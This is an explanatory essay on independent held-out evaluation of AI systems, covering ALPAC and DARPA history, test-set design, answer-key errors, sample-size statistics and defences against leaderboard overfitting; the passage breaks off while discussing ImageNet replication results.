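# Independent evaluation of AI systems on held-out data: how to run it and how to pay for it

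## How held-out testing works and where it came from

Independent evaluation of an AI system means that somebody other than its developer measures what the system can do. The evaluator usually does this with a held-out test set, a collection of questions and answers that it keeps from developers and uses only for scoring. An American defence agency institutionalised the practice in the 1980s by making it a condition of funding for research on speech and translation.

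### Training data, test data and a program that memorises

Most AI systems today learn from examples, called training data. A developer collects a large body of text, pictures or worked problems, and a program adjusts the system until its outputs fit them. An evaluator then measures how well the system performs on further examples, called test data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare systems tested on it. A leaderboard is a published ranking of systems by their scores on a benchmark.

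A system's score on questions from its training data is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Suppose a program is meant to add two-digit numbers. There are 8,100 possible questions, from 10 + 10 to 99 + 99. The developer supplies 1,000 of them with their answers, and the program simply stores the list. It looks up each question it is given and prints nothing if the question is missing. It scores 100% on the 1,000 stored questions, but so does a program that can really add, so that score can't distinguish the two. On 100 questions from the remaining 7,100, the program that adds gets all 100 right and the one that stores the list gets none.

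Real systems fall somewhere between the two, and a test that mixes old and new questions makes the two harder to tell apart. If a share *s* of the test questions also appeared in the training data, and the system gets all of those right and a share *a* of the new ones right, its score is *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*. With *a* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.25, the score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%. A reader who sees the 70% cannot work out the 60% without knowing *s*, which outsiders almost never know. Holding the test back is an attempt to keep *s* at zero, though questions can leak in several ways.

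### How two fields lost their funding

Long before machine learning was common, research funders were embarrassed by systems that did worse on unprepared material than on prepared material. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a small set of Russian sentences into English. In 1964, after supporting translation research for about a decade, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for a committee to advise them on it. John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the committee, which was called the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC.

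ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared sentences from the 1954 demonstration with the recent output of four systems on a Russian article about space biology. The demonstration sentences were short and clear ("TNT is prepared from coal"), while the newer output was hard to read. Two of the systems left the choice between "onion" and "bow" unresolved, and another translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee called the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". It also reported a study in which readers of raw machine translations in physics were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

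In *ALPAC*, a retrospective on the committee's work, Hutchins (1996) considered the comparison with 1954 a serious flaw because it set general-purpose systems, some of them still experimental, against a small demonstration that its makers had designed for a restricted set of sentences. That seems a fair criticism of how ALPAC judged ten years of work. It also explains why the demonstration had been worthless as a forecast, since nobody had tried the program on text its makers had not chosen.

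ALPAC's first recommendation was for research on practical methods of evaluating translations, but funders took the report as a reason to cut machine translation. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on it. Hutchins lists projects that continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975, and others that had ended before ALPAC reported. The linguist Mark Liberman therefore simplifies a little when he writes, in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015), that American funding for machine translation went to zero for more than twenty years.

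Pierce next attacked speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". He criticized the field's methods at least as much as its results. He wrote that the typical researcher builds an elaborate system that "either does very little or flops in an obscure way" and yields no definite knowledge. The work "has been an experience, not an experiment". He also accused the field of winning funding through glamour and deceit, which he said blinded the recipients as much as the funders.

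Furui (2015) recounts in *Whither Speech Recognition* that Bell Laboratories stopped its own speech recognition research as a result, and resumed it some years later when a researcher arrived on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tried a speech understanding programme in 1972 and cut it off after three years. Liberman dates the gap in American funding for speech recognition and translation research from 1975 to 1986.

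### The common task

By the mid-1980s many research managers still shared Pierce's view, while others thought the technology necessary and feasible. Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed a programme to meet Pierce's objections. Liberman describes two safeguards. First, a neutral agent would score every team on shared data with an objective measure, which protected the funder against glamour and deceit. Second, every team had to explain its methods to the sponsor and to its rivals when the results came out, so that people learned something even from failures. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of programme could have found funding in America at the time.

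The neutral agent was the National Bureau of Standards, a government measurement laboratory that soon became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under what became known as the common task method, a project began with a detailed task definition and an evaluation plan, which the organisers worked out with the researchers and then published. NIST also wrote and published the scoring software. The teams received training data and a "development test" set, while NIST withheld an "evaluation test" set for use in periodic public evaluations.

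Teams practise on the development set. They repeatedly adjust their systems against it, and their scores on it gradually rise for that reason alone. The evaluation set is free of this effect because teams have not been able to adjust their systems against it. By 1992 this three-way division was the "now-standard" DARPA approach, according to Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development*.

The first round, in March 1987, was much rougher than the scheme. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) reports that Texas Instruments recorded people reading sentences, and the Bureau picked 100 recordings for systems meant to understand any speaker and another 100 for systems tuned to one person. In the last week of February, it sent them to the two laboratories taking part, Carnegie Mellon University and the research company BBN. The original plan had called for 1,200 recordings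 in each group, but the participants agreed that so many would take too long to process and weren't needed to establish how good the systems were.

A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none. The 100 any-speaker sentences contained 836 words, so each misheard word changed the word score by about 0.12 percentage points, while each sentence with an error changed the sentence score by one point. Three speakers also visited each laboratory to read 30 sentences aloud in a live test. The systems processed three to five sentences in half an hour, and the speakers then recorded the rest for later processing.

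The test was only partly secret. BBN had written the pool of sentences from which the test came, and both laboratories had the full text of that pool. Some of their grammars (the rules that define which word sequences a recogniser expects) fitted the whole pool, including the test sentences, so only the recordings were new to the systems. Each laboratory could also score itself with its own software. The rules forbade tuning a system on the test material but allowed exceptions for comparing grammars, algorithms and much else. Pallett admitted that these exceptions were broad enough to limit any future use of the material, since testing many variants on it amounts to training on it.

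NIST closed some of these gaps quickly. According to Pallett's summary of the programme, by early 1989 NIST had a uniform scoring procedure and software to carry it out. It had supplied the material for three rounds of tests and was supplying it for a fourth. Two more laboratories, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SRI, had joined the early rounds. Pallett expected AT&T Bell Laboratories, Pierce's old employer, to take part in the next round.

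### Why it worked

Liberman's first explanation is that the arrangement let funding start, because a sponsor could no longer mistake a good demonstration for a good system, and continue, because the sponsor could measure progress over time. In his experience error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data, and most of the gain comes from many small improvements. If a system starts with 30% of words wrong and the rate falls by a tenth each year, it reaches 27% after one year and just under 18% after five. Nobody watching a demonstration would notice the first year's improvement, but a programme manager with five annual results on a common scale can show the progress to the people who set the budget.

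Comparing scores from year to year shows progress only if each year's held-out test set is about as hard as the last. Otherwise, the trend may reflect changes in the difficulty of the questions. Steady improvement isn't guaranteed either. Liberman notes that some fifteen years before he spoke, systems for transcribing telephone conversations were stuck at getting 20% to 30% of words wrong.

His other explanations concern the researchers. Many of them disliked the scheme at first and compared it to being back in first grade. But the scoring software was public and automatic, so teams could run it on the development data whenever they liked. People who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Shared data and a shared measure also made results comparable between laboratories, and taking part became valuable enough that some groups joined without DARPA's money,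 so DARPA got their work for free. An abstract that AAAS (2011) published for its annual meeting describes the same change, from "an attempt to ensure against fraud" to a means of technical communication. The practice spread well beyond DARPA's contractors. Liberman found that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published data set or a formal evaluation metric. All 274 at the field's main conference in 2010 used published data and published evaluation methods.

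In a 2017 essay on fifty years of data science, the statistician David Donoho argues that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially the ones that applied this method systematically. In his account, the method consists of public training data, enrolled competitors, and a referee who runs each entry against test data that the competitors cannot see and reports the score automatically. He calls this, together with a research culture focused more on prediction than explanation, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. The combination focuses everyone on measured performance, lets large numbers of people compete, and makes judging efficient and unemotional. The winning entry has also already been tested, so it is close to practical use. DARPA extended the method to translation, fingerprint recognition and information retrieval, and later challenges such as ImageNet (for images)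 and CASP (for protein structures) share its main features.

Donoho's claim is probably too strong as a causal claim, because nobody ran a comparable research programme without a common task alongside DARPA's. Problems that a computer can score automatically may also be the ones where machine learning would have done well anyway. In addition, the people who designed the method are among the main sources on it. A summary of Wayne and Liberman's later history, printed by AAAI, the main American association for AI research, credits strong multiyear funding, larger data sets and faster computers as well as the common task. The claim about funding is better supported, because it requires only that sponsors who had refused to pay for a decade started paying once they could check the results, and the accounts agree on that.

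### Four roles

Any test of an AI system requires someone to write it, run it, supply the system being tested and pay for the work. DARPA's design assigned these roles largely to different parties, although they still overlapped in 1987. The right-hand column shows a common arrangement today, in which an AI company reports its own model's score on a benchmark that outsiders wrote.

| Role | DARPA speech test, March 1987 | DARPA speech tests by 1989 | Company reporting its own score |
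|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | BBN (sentences), Texas Instruments (recordings), the Bureau (selection) | NIST supplies the test material | Outside researchers |
| Runs and scores it | BBN and Carnegie Mellon, with their own software | Laboratories run their systems; NIST supplies scoring software and analyses results | The company |
| Is measured | BBN and Carnegie Mellon | BBN, Carnegie Mellon, Lincoln Laboratory, SRI | The company |
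| Pays | DARPA | DARPA | The company |

In Donoho's description, competitors hand over their systems and the referee runs them. Even the 1989 version did not go that far. DARPA's laboratories received the test recordings and ran their own recognisers, so the sponsor had to trust them to follow the rules. The laboratories also helped to make the rules. A committee of twelve settled the scoring procedures for DARPA's next speech corpus, and according to Doddington's list, one member came from NIST and most of the others from competing laboratories. The members could not agree on whether every team should train on the same data. Some wanted to be free to improve their systems by adding more data, while others wanted to know what had caused an improvement, so the committee recommended several alternative conditions.

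DARPA paid for the evaluations throughout and had no system of its own competing in them. It wanted accurate scores because it was going to base spending decisions on them. A company that publishes scores with a new model has a reason to want high scores, since they help sell the product. If the company also wrote the benchmark, it fills all four roles. Even on someone else's benchmark, it chooses which results to publish and which harness to use, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits with which the model runs.

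That last choice matters even when everyone is honest and no question has leaked. Suppose a model would get 70% of questions right in the long run on each of five equally hard tests, and each test has 100 questions. Each score then has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The best of the five scores will average about 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so a company that publishes only its best result will report about 75%. This five-point overstatement disappears only if whoever runs the tests has to publish all five scores; keeping the questions secret doesn't reduce it.

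## Designing the held-out test set

Whoever writes a held-out test set decides what ability it should measure, where the questions come from, how to check them, how many to include and how to divide them. A mistake in any of these decisions distorts the scores even if no question leaks.

### What the test should show

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises outside evaluators to settle the purpose of an evaluation first, and then define exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote it as guidance on choosing among existing tests, but the same order suits someone writing a new one.

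*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a combination of an ability, a task that stands for it and a scoring rule. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, uses school mathematics word problems to stand for multi-step mathematical reasoning, and counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the key. The score is good evidence about reasoning only if the problems demand reasoning and not much else. A system can reason well and still lose marks because it prints its answer in the wrong format. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure.

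Bean and colleagues reviewed how well published language model benchmarks handle this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine specialists then read those, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it measured | 78.2% |
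| Gave evidence that the test measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Wrote at least some new questions by hand | 43.3% |
| Reused material from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Used some questions generated by a language model | 31.2% |
| Drew at least some questions at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

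Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned abilities whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. The 53.4% figure is probably too high, because the reviewers counted an author's argument that a design reflects what users want as evidence. The figures also depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review covers what papers contain, so it doesn't measure how many of the benchmarks give misleading scores, and it leaves out tests that companies released without going through a conference. The very low figure for statistical tests depends least on judgement.

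### Where the questions come from

A held-out test needs new questions because developers may already have trained on anything public, though reusing old questions is cheaper. Old questions also keep features that suited their original purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a score on it would not predict how a system copes with larger numbers. It is safer to map out the range of tasks first and then sample from every part of it.

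Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level items, relied on newly written questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to the research group Epoch AI. The organisers removed any question that an AI system answered correctly during testing, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* in Neuroscience News.

Removing the questions that an existing AI system answers correctly keeps a test hard, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a system that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and the system used for filtering solves 80% of the other 950. The filter removes those 760 questions. If all 50 questions with wrong keys remain, they make up 21% of the 240 left, up from 5% of the original set.

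*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often the pictures that classifiers miss are mislabelled, using 50,000 ImageNet pictures that other researchers had relabelled by hand. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among pictures that one standard classifier missed and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers missed. Only 11% of this last group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard example a test author would want.

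Checking the items that survive filtering by hand seems to help. ImageNet-A is a published set of pictures that a classifier had failed, from which people then picked out the clear images of single objects. Guo found that about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The human check doesn't fully explain this result, because ImageNet-A also uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which weakens the effect. Filtering with a company's model also means sending that company the questions, so an evaluator who wants a fully private set has to filter with models on its own machines.

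### Checking the answer key

*HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the defects in Humanity's Last Exam by where they occur. A question may be ambiguous or lack a condition needed to solve it, an answer may be wrong or incomplete, and a worked solution may contain false reasoning. Grading software also makes mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows a grader giving no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18.

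Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. On the three that drew on public exercises or were of similar difficulty, the physicists examined 152 answers that had been marked wrong and found the model at fault in four. After they dropped faulty questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. That increase probably overstates the problem, because they checked only questions the model had failed on every attempt, so any faulty question it had passed stayed in. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, gives more reliable evidence. The auditors kept 49 problems, repaired 29 of them and used the same grading method before and after, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Even there, they could see the model's answers while judging the questions, which may have swayed them.

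Wrong keys do the most damage near the top of the scale. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong and a system answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, it scores about (1 − *e*)*a*, ignoring the odd mistake that matches a wrong key. With 5% wrong keys, a perfect system scores 95%, one that errs on 1% of questions scores 94.05%, and one that errs on 3% scores 92.15%. The third system makes three times as many mistakes as the second, but its apparent error rate (7.85% against 5.95%) is only about a third higher. Readers may also mistake the missing five points for problems that AI can't solve yet. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) adds that when the leading systems are within a point of each other, a few percent of wrong labels can decide their order.

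Having experts review every question several times is expensive. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes using a panel of models to rank the 4,917 items in a test of word meanings by how strongly the models' predictions conflicted with the answer key. Human experts then judged the minority that looked suspicious, using a rule fixed in advance. Sander Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the rest. But 3% of a thousand unflagged questions is still 30, so experts should also check a random sample of unflagged questions.

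### How many questions

The questions in a test are a sample of those its author could have asked. If a system would answer a share *p* of all those possible questions correctly, its score on *n* independent questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. At 50% accuracy, 100 questions give a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points, and a margin of about 10 points either way. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

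Most users of a test want to know whether one system is better than another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions this takes:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *d*²

Here *d* is the true difference between the systems, and *v* is the variance of the difference between their marks on a question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* (its power).

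If two systems would score 70% and 73% in the long run, and each answers its own random sample of questions, *v* is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.4071, and each needs about 3,550 questions. If both answer the same questions and exactly one system is right on 10% of them, then only the better system is right on 6.5% of the questions, and only the weaker one on 3.5%. In that case *v* is 0.10 − 0.03², or 0.0991, and about 860 questions are enough. Fewer questions are needed because the two systems get the same mark on the other 90%, which add almost no noise to the comparison.

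| Systems compared | Separate questions (each) | Same questions, marks differ on 20% | Same questions, marks differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 71% | 32,600 | 15,700 | 7,840 |
| 70% and 73% | 3,550 | 1,740 | 860 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 620 | 310 |

An evaluator gains a lot by keeping every answer and running older systems on the current questions, because two published totals are not enough for the paired calculation. Miller works through a similar example and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites a 2020 study that found many standard language test sets were too small to reliably detect the improvements researchers were claiming.

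Tests that need expert authors often can't reach 1,000 questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the marks helps a little. In Miller's example, with yes-or-no marks and evenly spread difficulty, asking twice cuts the variance by a third. More repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also warn that the usual formula gives margins of error that are too narrow on small tests. If a system gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 84% to 100%.

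All of this assumes that the questions are independent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and measured how much scores varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set had ten variants of each of ten templates. The textbook correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions from each source and ρ measures how alike results are within a source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so the 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 independent ones. Results on programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with ρ around 0.04. Because variants can easily make a test look larger than it is, an evaluator should report the number of sources next to the number of questions.

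When another AI system grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add error that the formula leaves out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so accurate margins of error would have been two to three times as wide. Adding questions doesn't fix this if the same grader marks all of them.

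### Public, semi-private and private sets

Evaluators often divide the finished questions into three sets. The public set is open to anyone, and developers can use it to learn the format and practise. The semi-private set is for testing systems that run on an outside company's servers. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a contest in solving abstract puzzles, explains that these questions are unpublished but could leak because the company's servers receive them. The private set never leaves the evaluator's control.

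Scores on the public and private sets are comparable only if the sets are equally hard. Suppose a system gets 80% on the public set and 65% on the private one. If the sets are large and equally hard, the system has probably learned the public questions or something close to them. If the private questions are harder, a system that has never seen either set could show the same gap. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with their first puzzle benchmark, whose public evaluation set was generally easier than its private one.

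Assigning questions to sets at random prevents systematic differences between the sets, but small sets can still differ by chance. If a system gets 75% right in the long run, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 120 questions has a standard error of 5.6 points. Testing the questions on people and balancing the sets by difficulty can reduce this difference. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues recruited 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles. They calculated the share of people who fully solved each puzzle, then grouped the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the three sets. They included a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it. They also looked for pairs of puzzles that a single program could probably solve, so that practice on one would not reveal how to solve the other.

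The one-point match is only approximate. The semi-private and private sets have 120 puzzles each (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and between two and ten people tried each puzzle, so the human averages are uncertain by about a point or more. Puzzles that are equally difficult for people may also differ in difficulty for AI systems, particularly because most of the newly written puzzles went into the hidden sets. It is reassuring that a system Johan Land built later scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set (*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, 2026). That gap is smaller than the 4-point standard error of the semi-private score alone, and data-retention rules limited the tools his system could use on the semi-private run.

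The ARC Prize Foundation, which created these puzzles, has since deliberately stopped matching its public and hidden sets. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public puzzle games and 110 hidden ones that are harder and work differently. The foundation argues that developers can now train on huge numbers of imitation puzzles, so a system can do well on hidden puzzles that resemble the public ones without being able to handle anything new. As evidence, it reports that a Google model used the benchmark's colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them. This is good evidence that the model had encountered the format before, but it doesn't show how much that raised the model's score. Under the new design, a gap between public and hidden scores no longer reveals overfitting, and the official leaderboard omits public scores. To limit the difficulty, the foundation required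 that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finish it.

### What to hide and what to publish

Hiding the questions makes it harder to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors like those Ansari and colleagues found. Some researchers want everything published. They argue that hiding any part of the test makes bias more likely and favours whoever has access to that part, and that evaluators should deal with contamination by adding new questions. Others want to keep nearly everything secret, because AI systems can memorise so much that a published test soon stops measuring anything.

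Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose hiding a test's questions, answer keys and rules for marking answers and combining marks into a score, while publishing what ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this approach on the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They note that AI tests need stricter secrecy, since a person remembers only part of an exam while a company's server receives the full text of every question. They also draw on economic models in which hiding part of an evaluation discourages gaming, though they acknowledge others in which secrecy backfires, for instance when the evaluator doesn't know what developers believe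 about the hidden rule.

The proposal answers part of the objection. A published design lets outsiders judge whether the test has a sensible purpose, enough questions and a fair way of sampling them, but not whether the answer key for a particular question is right. The review of 445 benchmarks suggests that many authors have not dealt with these design points even in public benchmarks. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't verify results or study errors on individual questions in SEAL, a set of private leaderboards run by the company Scale AI.

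CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, shows how large the remaining doubt can be. Ansari and colleagues had the questions but not the official answers, so their physicists worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Using their own answers and grading, and before revising any questions, the auditors gave it 82.6% on 56 of those problems. Leaving out 14 problems can't explain the gap. Even if the model had solved only those 56, it would have scored 80% on the official test, so the official grading must have rejected many answers that the auditors accepted. An outsider can't tell which side was right without the official answers and the marks for each question, and a fuller description of the benchmark's design would not help.

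One way to narrow the gap is to publish the grading software, which Truong and colleagues would count as test content and keep secret. They worry that developers will optimise for a scoring rule they know, and they see that risk in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer and the formula that turns votes into rankings is public. The risk is smaller when questions have definite answers. The National Bureau of Standards and its successor published their scoring software for the DARPA speech tests without revealing the test recordings. If the physics grader had been published, anyone could have discovered that it rejected equivalent expressions.

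The other is to let outsiders inspect a random sample of the questions, either by publishing it or by having them sign a confidentiality agreement. If 3% of the answer keys were wrong, someone checking 100 random questions would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. Publishing 100 of 1,000 questions and dropping them from the test would widen the margin of error at 50% accuracy only from 3.1 to 3.3 percentage points. Someone other than the evaluator should draw the sample, because the evaluator could leave out questions it has doubts about.

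## Limiting what repeated scoring gives away

A hidden test can gradually become less reliable even if the evaluator keeps every question secret, because each score it reports reveals a little about the answers. Using these scores to fit a system to the test is called adaptive overfitting. It raises the system's score on that test but not on new questions.

### Fitting a test through its scores

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that requires no ability to answer the questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random. The sheets' scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The participant then reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, so a score of 48.5% becomes 51.5%. The average rises to about 51.3%.

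The participant then makes a final sheet from the majority answer to each question. On average, 51.3 of the 100 sheets have the right answer to a given question, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. The final sheet scores about 60% on this test and would score 50% on any other test. In Blum and Hardt's original version, the participant throws away the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which leaves about 50 sheets and a final score of about 57%.

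The result depends on the ratio of submissions to questions. These are the expected scores of the final sheet when the participant reverses the low-scoring ones:

| Questions in the test | 10 submissions | 100 submissions | 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 79% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 60% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 53% | 60% |

In the contests that Blum and Hardt studied, participants could see the questions but not the answers. Hiding the questions as well doesn't stop the attack, because a participant can submit programs that each turn the text of a question into an arbitrary but repeatable yes or no. Such a program works exactly like a random answer sheet. Open-ended questions are harder to attack, since random guesses are almost always wrong. But a participant can still take two real systems' answers, choose randomly between them wherever they differ, and keep the mixtures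 that score well.

Honest developers can do a milder version of this by accident if they try 100 settings of a system, keep those that score above average and combine them.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to limit submissions. The gain from the attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so an evaluator has to cut submissions to a quarter to halve the gain. Keeping the gain to 3 points on a 1,000-question test would mean allowing only about nine submissions.

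A limit also works only if each participant has one account. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) quotes the organisers of ToothFairy2, a medical imaging contest that counted only each team's latest entry. The organisers found several accounts with identical scores across many test cases, which independently trained models would almost never produce. The account holders did not reply to questions, and the organisers removed the duplicates before calculating the final ranking.

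Rounding the scores gives limited protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when each reported score is off by up to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions that is 3.2 percentage points, and rounding coarsely enough to interfere with the attack would hide most of the differences people want the test to show. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, rounded to five decimal places at the time, which gave no protection on a test of realistic size.

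Kaggle's main safeguard is a final set that it scores once. It randomly splits the hidden answers into two sets, using one for a public leaderboard during the contest and the other to decide the winner after entries close. In a photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt examined, the public leaderboard used 3,600 examples and the final ranking used 8,400. Participants get no feedback from the final set, so they can't fit their systems to it. The split makes the public set smaller and its scores noisier, and the evaluator needs a new final set for the next contest.

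The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own proposal, protects the public leaderboard itself. The evaluator fixes a margin and then treats each submission as follows:

1. It scores the submission privately.
2. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than the margin, it reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise it reports the previous best again.

With a margin of one point and a previous best of 70%, a submission that scores 70.6% is reported as 70%, and one that scores 71.4% is reported as 71%. Most random answer sheets therefore give the attacker no information, and each success makes the next one harder. A participant's reported score can also rise by one point only about 100 times, however many entries it makes.

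Blum and Hardt prove that after *k* submissions on *n* questions, the gap between the reported best and the true best is, with high probability, at most a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). With ordinary scoring, the attack can produce an error proportional to √(*k*/*n*). On 1,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the attack's error by ten and Blum and Hardt's bound by only 1.12. They show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k*/*n*). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, brought the upper and lower bounds closer together with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/*n*^0.4.

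These guarantees are very loose for tests of ordinary size. For 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the leaderboard is within about 33 points of the truth, even with the best choice of margin. Reducing that to 3 points takes about a million questions. The evidence that the Ladder works on smaller tests comes from simulations in which Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. Ordinary scoring soon showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder showed only a small one.

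For those simulations they used a version that sets its margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry's score and the previous best on the same questions. If the two entries get different marks on 10% of 1,000 questions, the margin is about one percentage point. They also ran this version on 1,785 real entries to the photo-quality contest, and it changed only a few places in the top ten. That contest had little overfitting, so this result shows only that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable.

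It withholds small real gains until they add up to more than the margin, which is a drawback in a field that advances mostly by small improvements. Extra accounts also weaken it. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, gives feedback on every submission. It requires a training set that participants can see and a hidden set of the same kind. When a participant asks how accurate a system is, an algorithm named Thresholdout compares the system's accuracy on the two sets. If the figures are close, the participant receives the training-set figure, which they could have calculated themselves. If they differ by more than a threshold, the participant receives the hidden-set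 figure with a little random noise added. A system that scores 82% on the training set and 81% on the hidden set would get "82%", while one that scores 95% and 80% might get "79.4%". According to IBM Research (2015), the method reveals nothing to an analyst who hasn't overfitted, and the noise keeps the others from fitting the hidden set.

*The Generic Holdout* compares how many questions about the data each approach can support when every question may depend on earlier answers. The number grows linearly with the size of the hidden set under ordinary use and quadratically with the reusable holdout. The algorithm can also warn users when they are exhausting a data set, according to *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015), a University of Pennsylvania press release. But it depends on the visible and hidden sets being equally hard. If the hidden set is harder,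 every system's accuracy differs between the two sets, and the algorithm keeps revealing hidden-set scores. It would therefore not suit a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, whose public and hidden games differ on purpose.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

Two studies from 2019 looked for adaptive overfitting in fields that had reused the same tests for years, and found much less than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. For ImageNet, the researchers collected 10,000 new pictures from the same photo-sharing site and period, and had paid workers check them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

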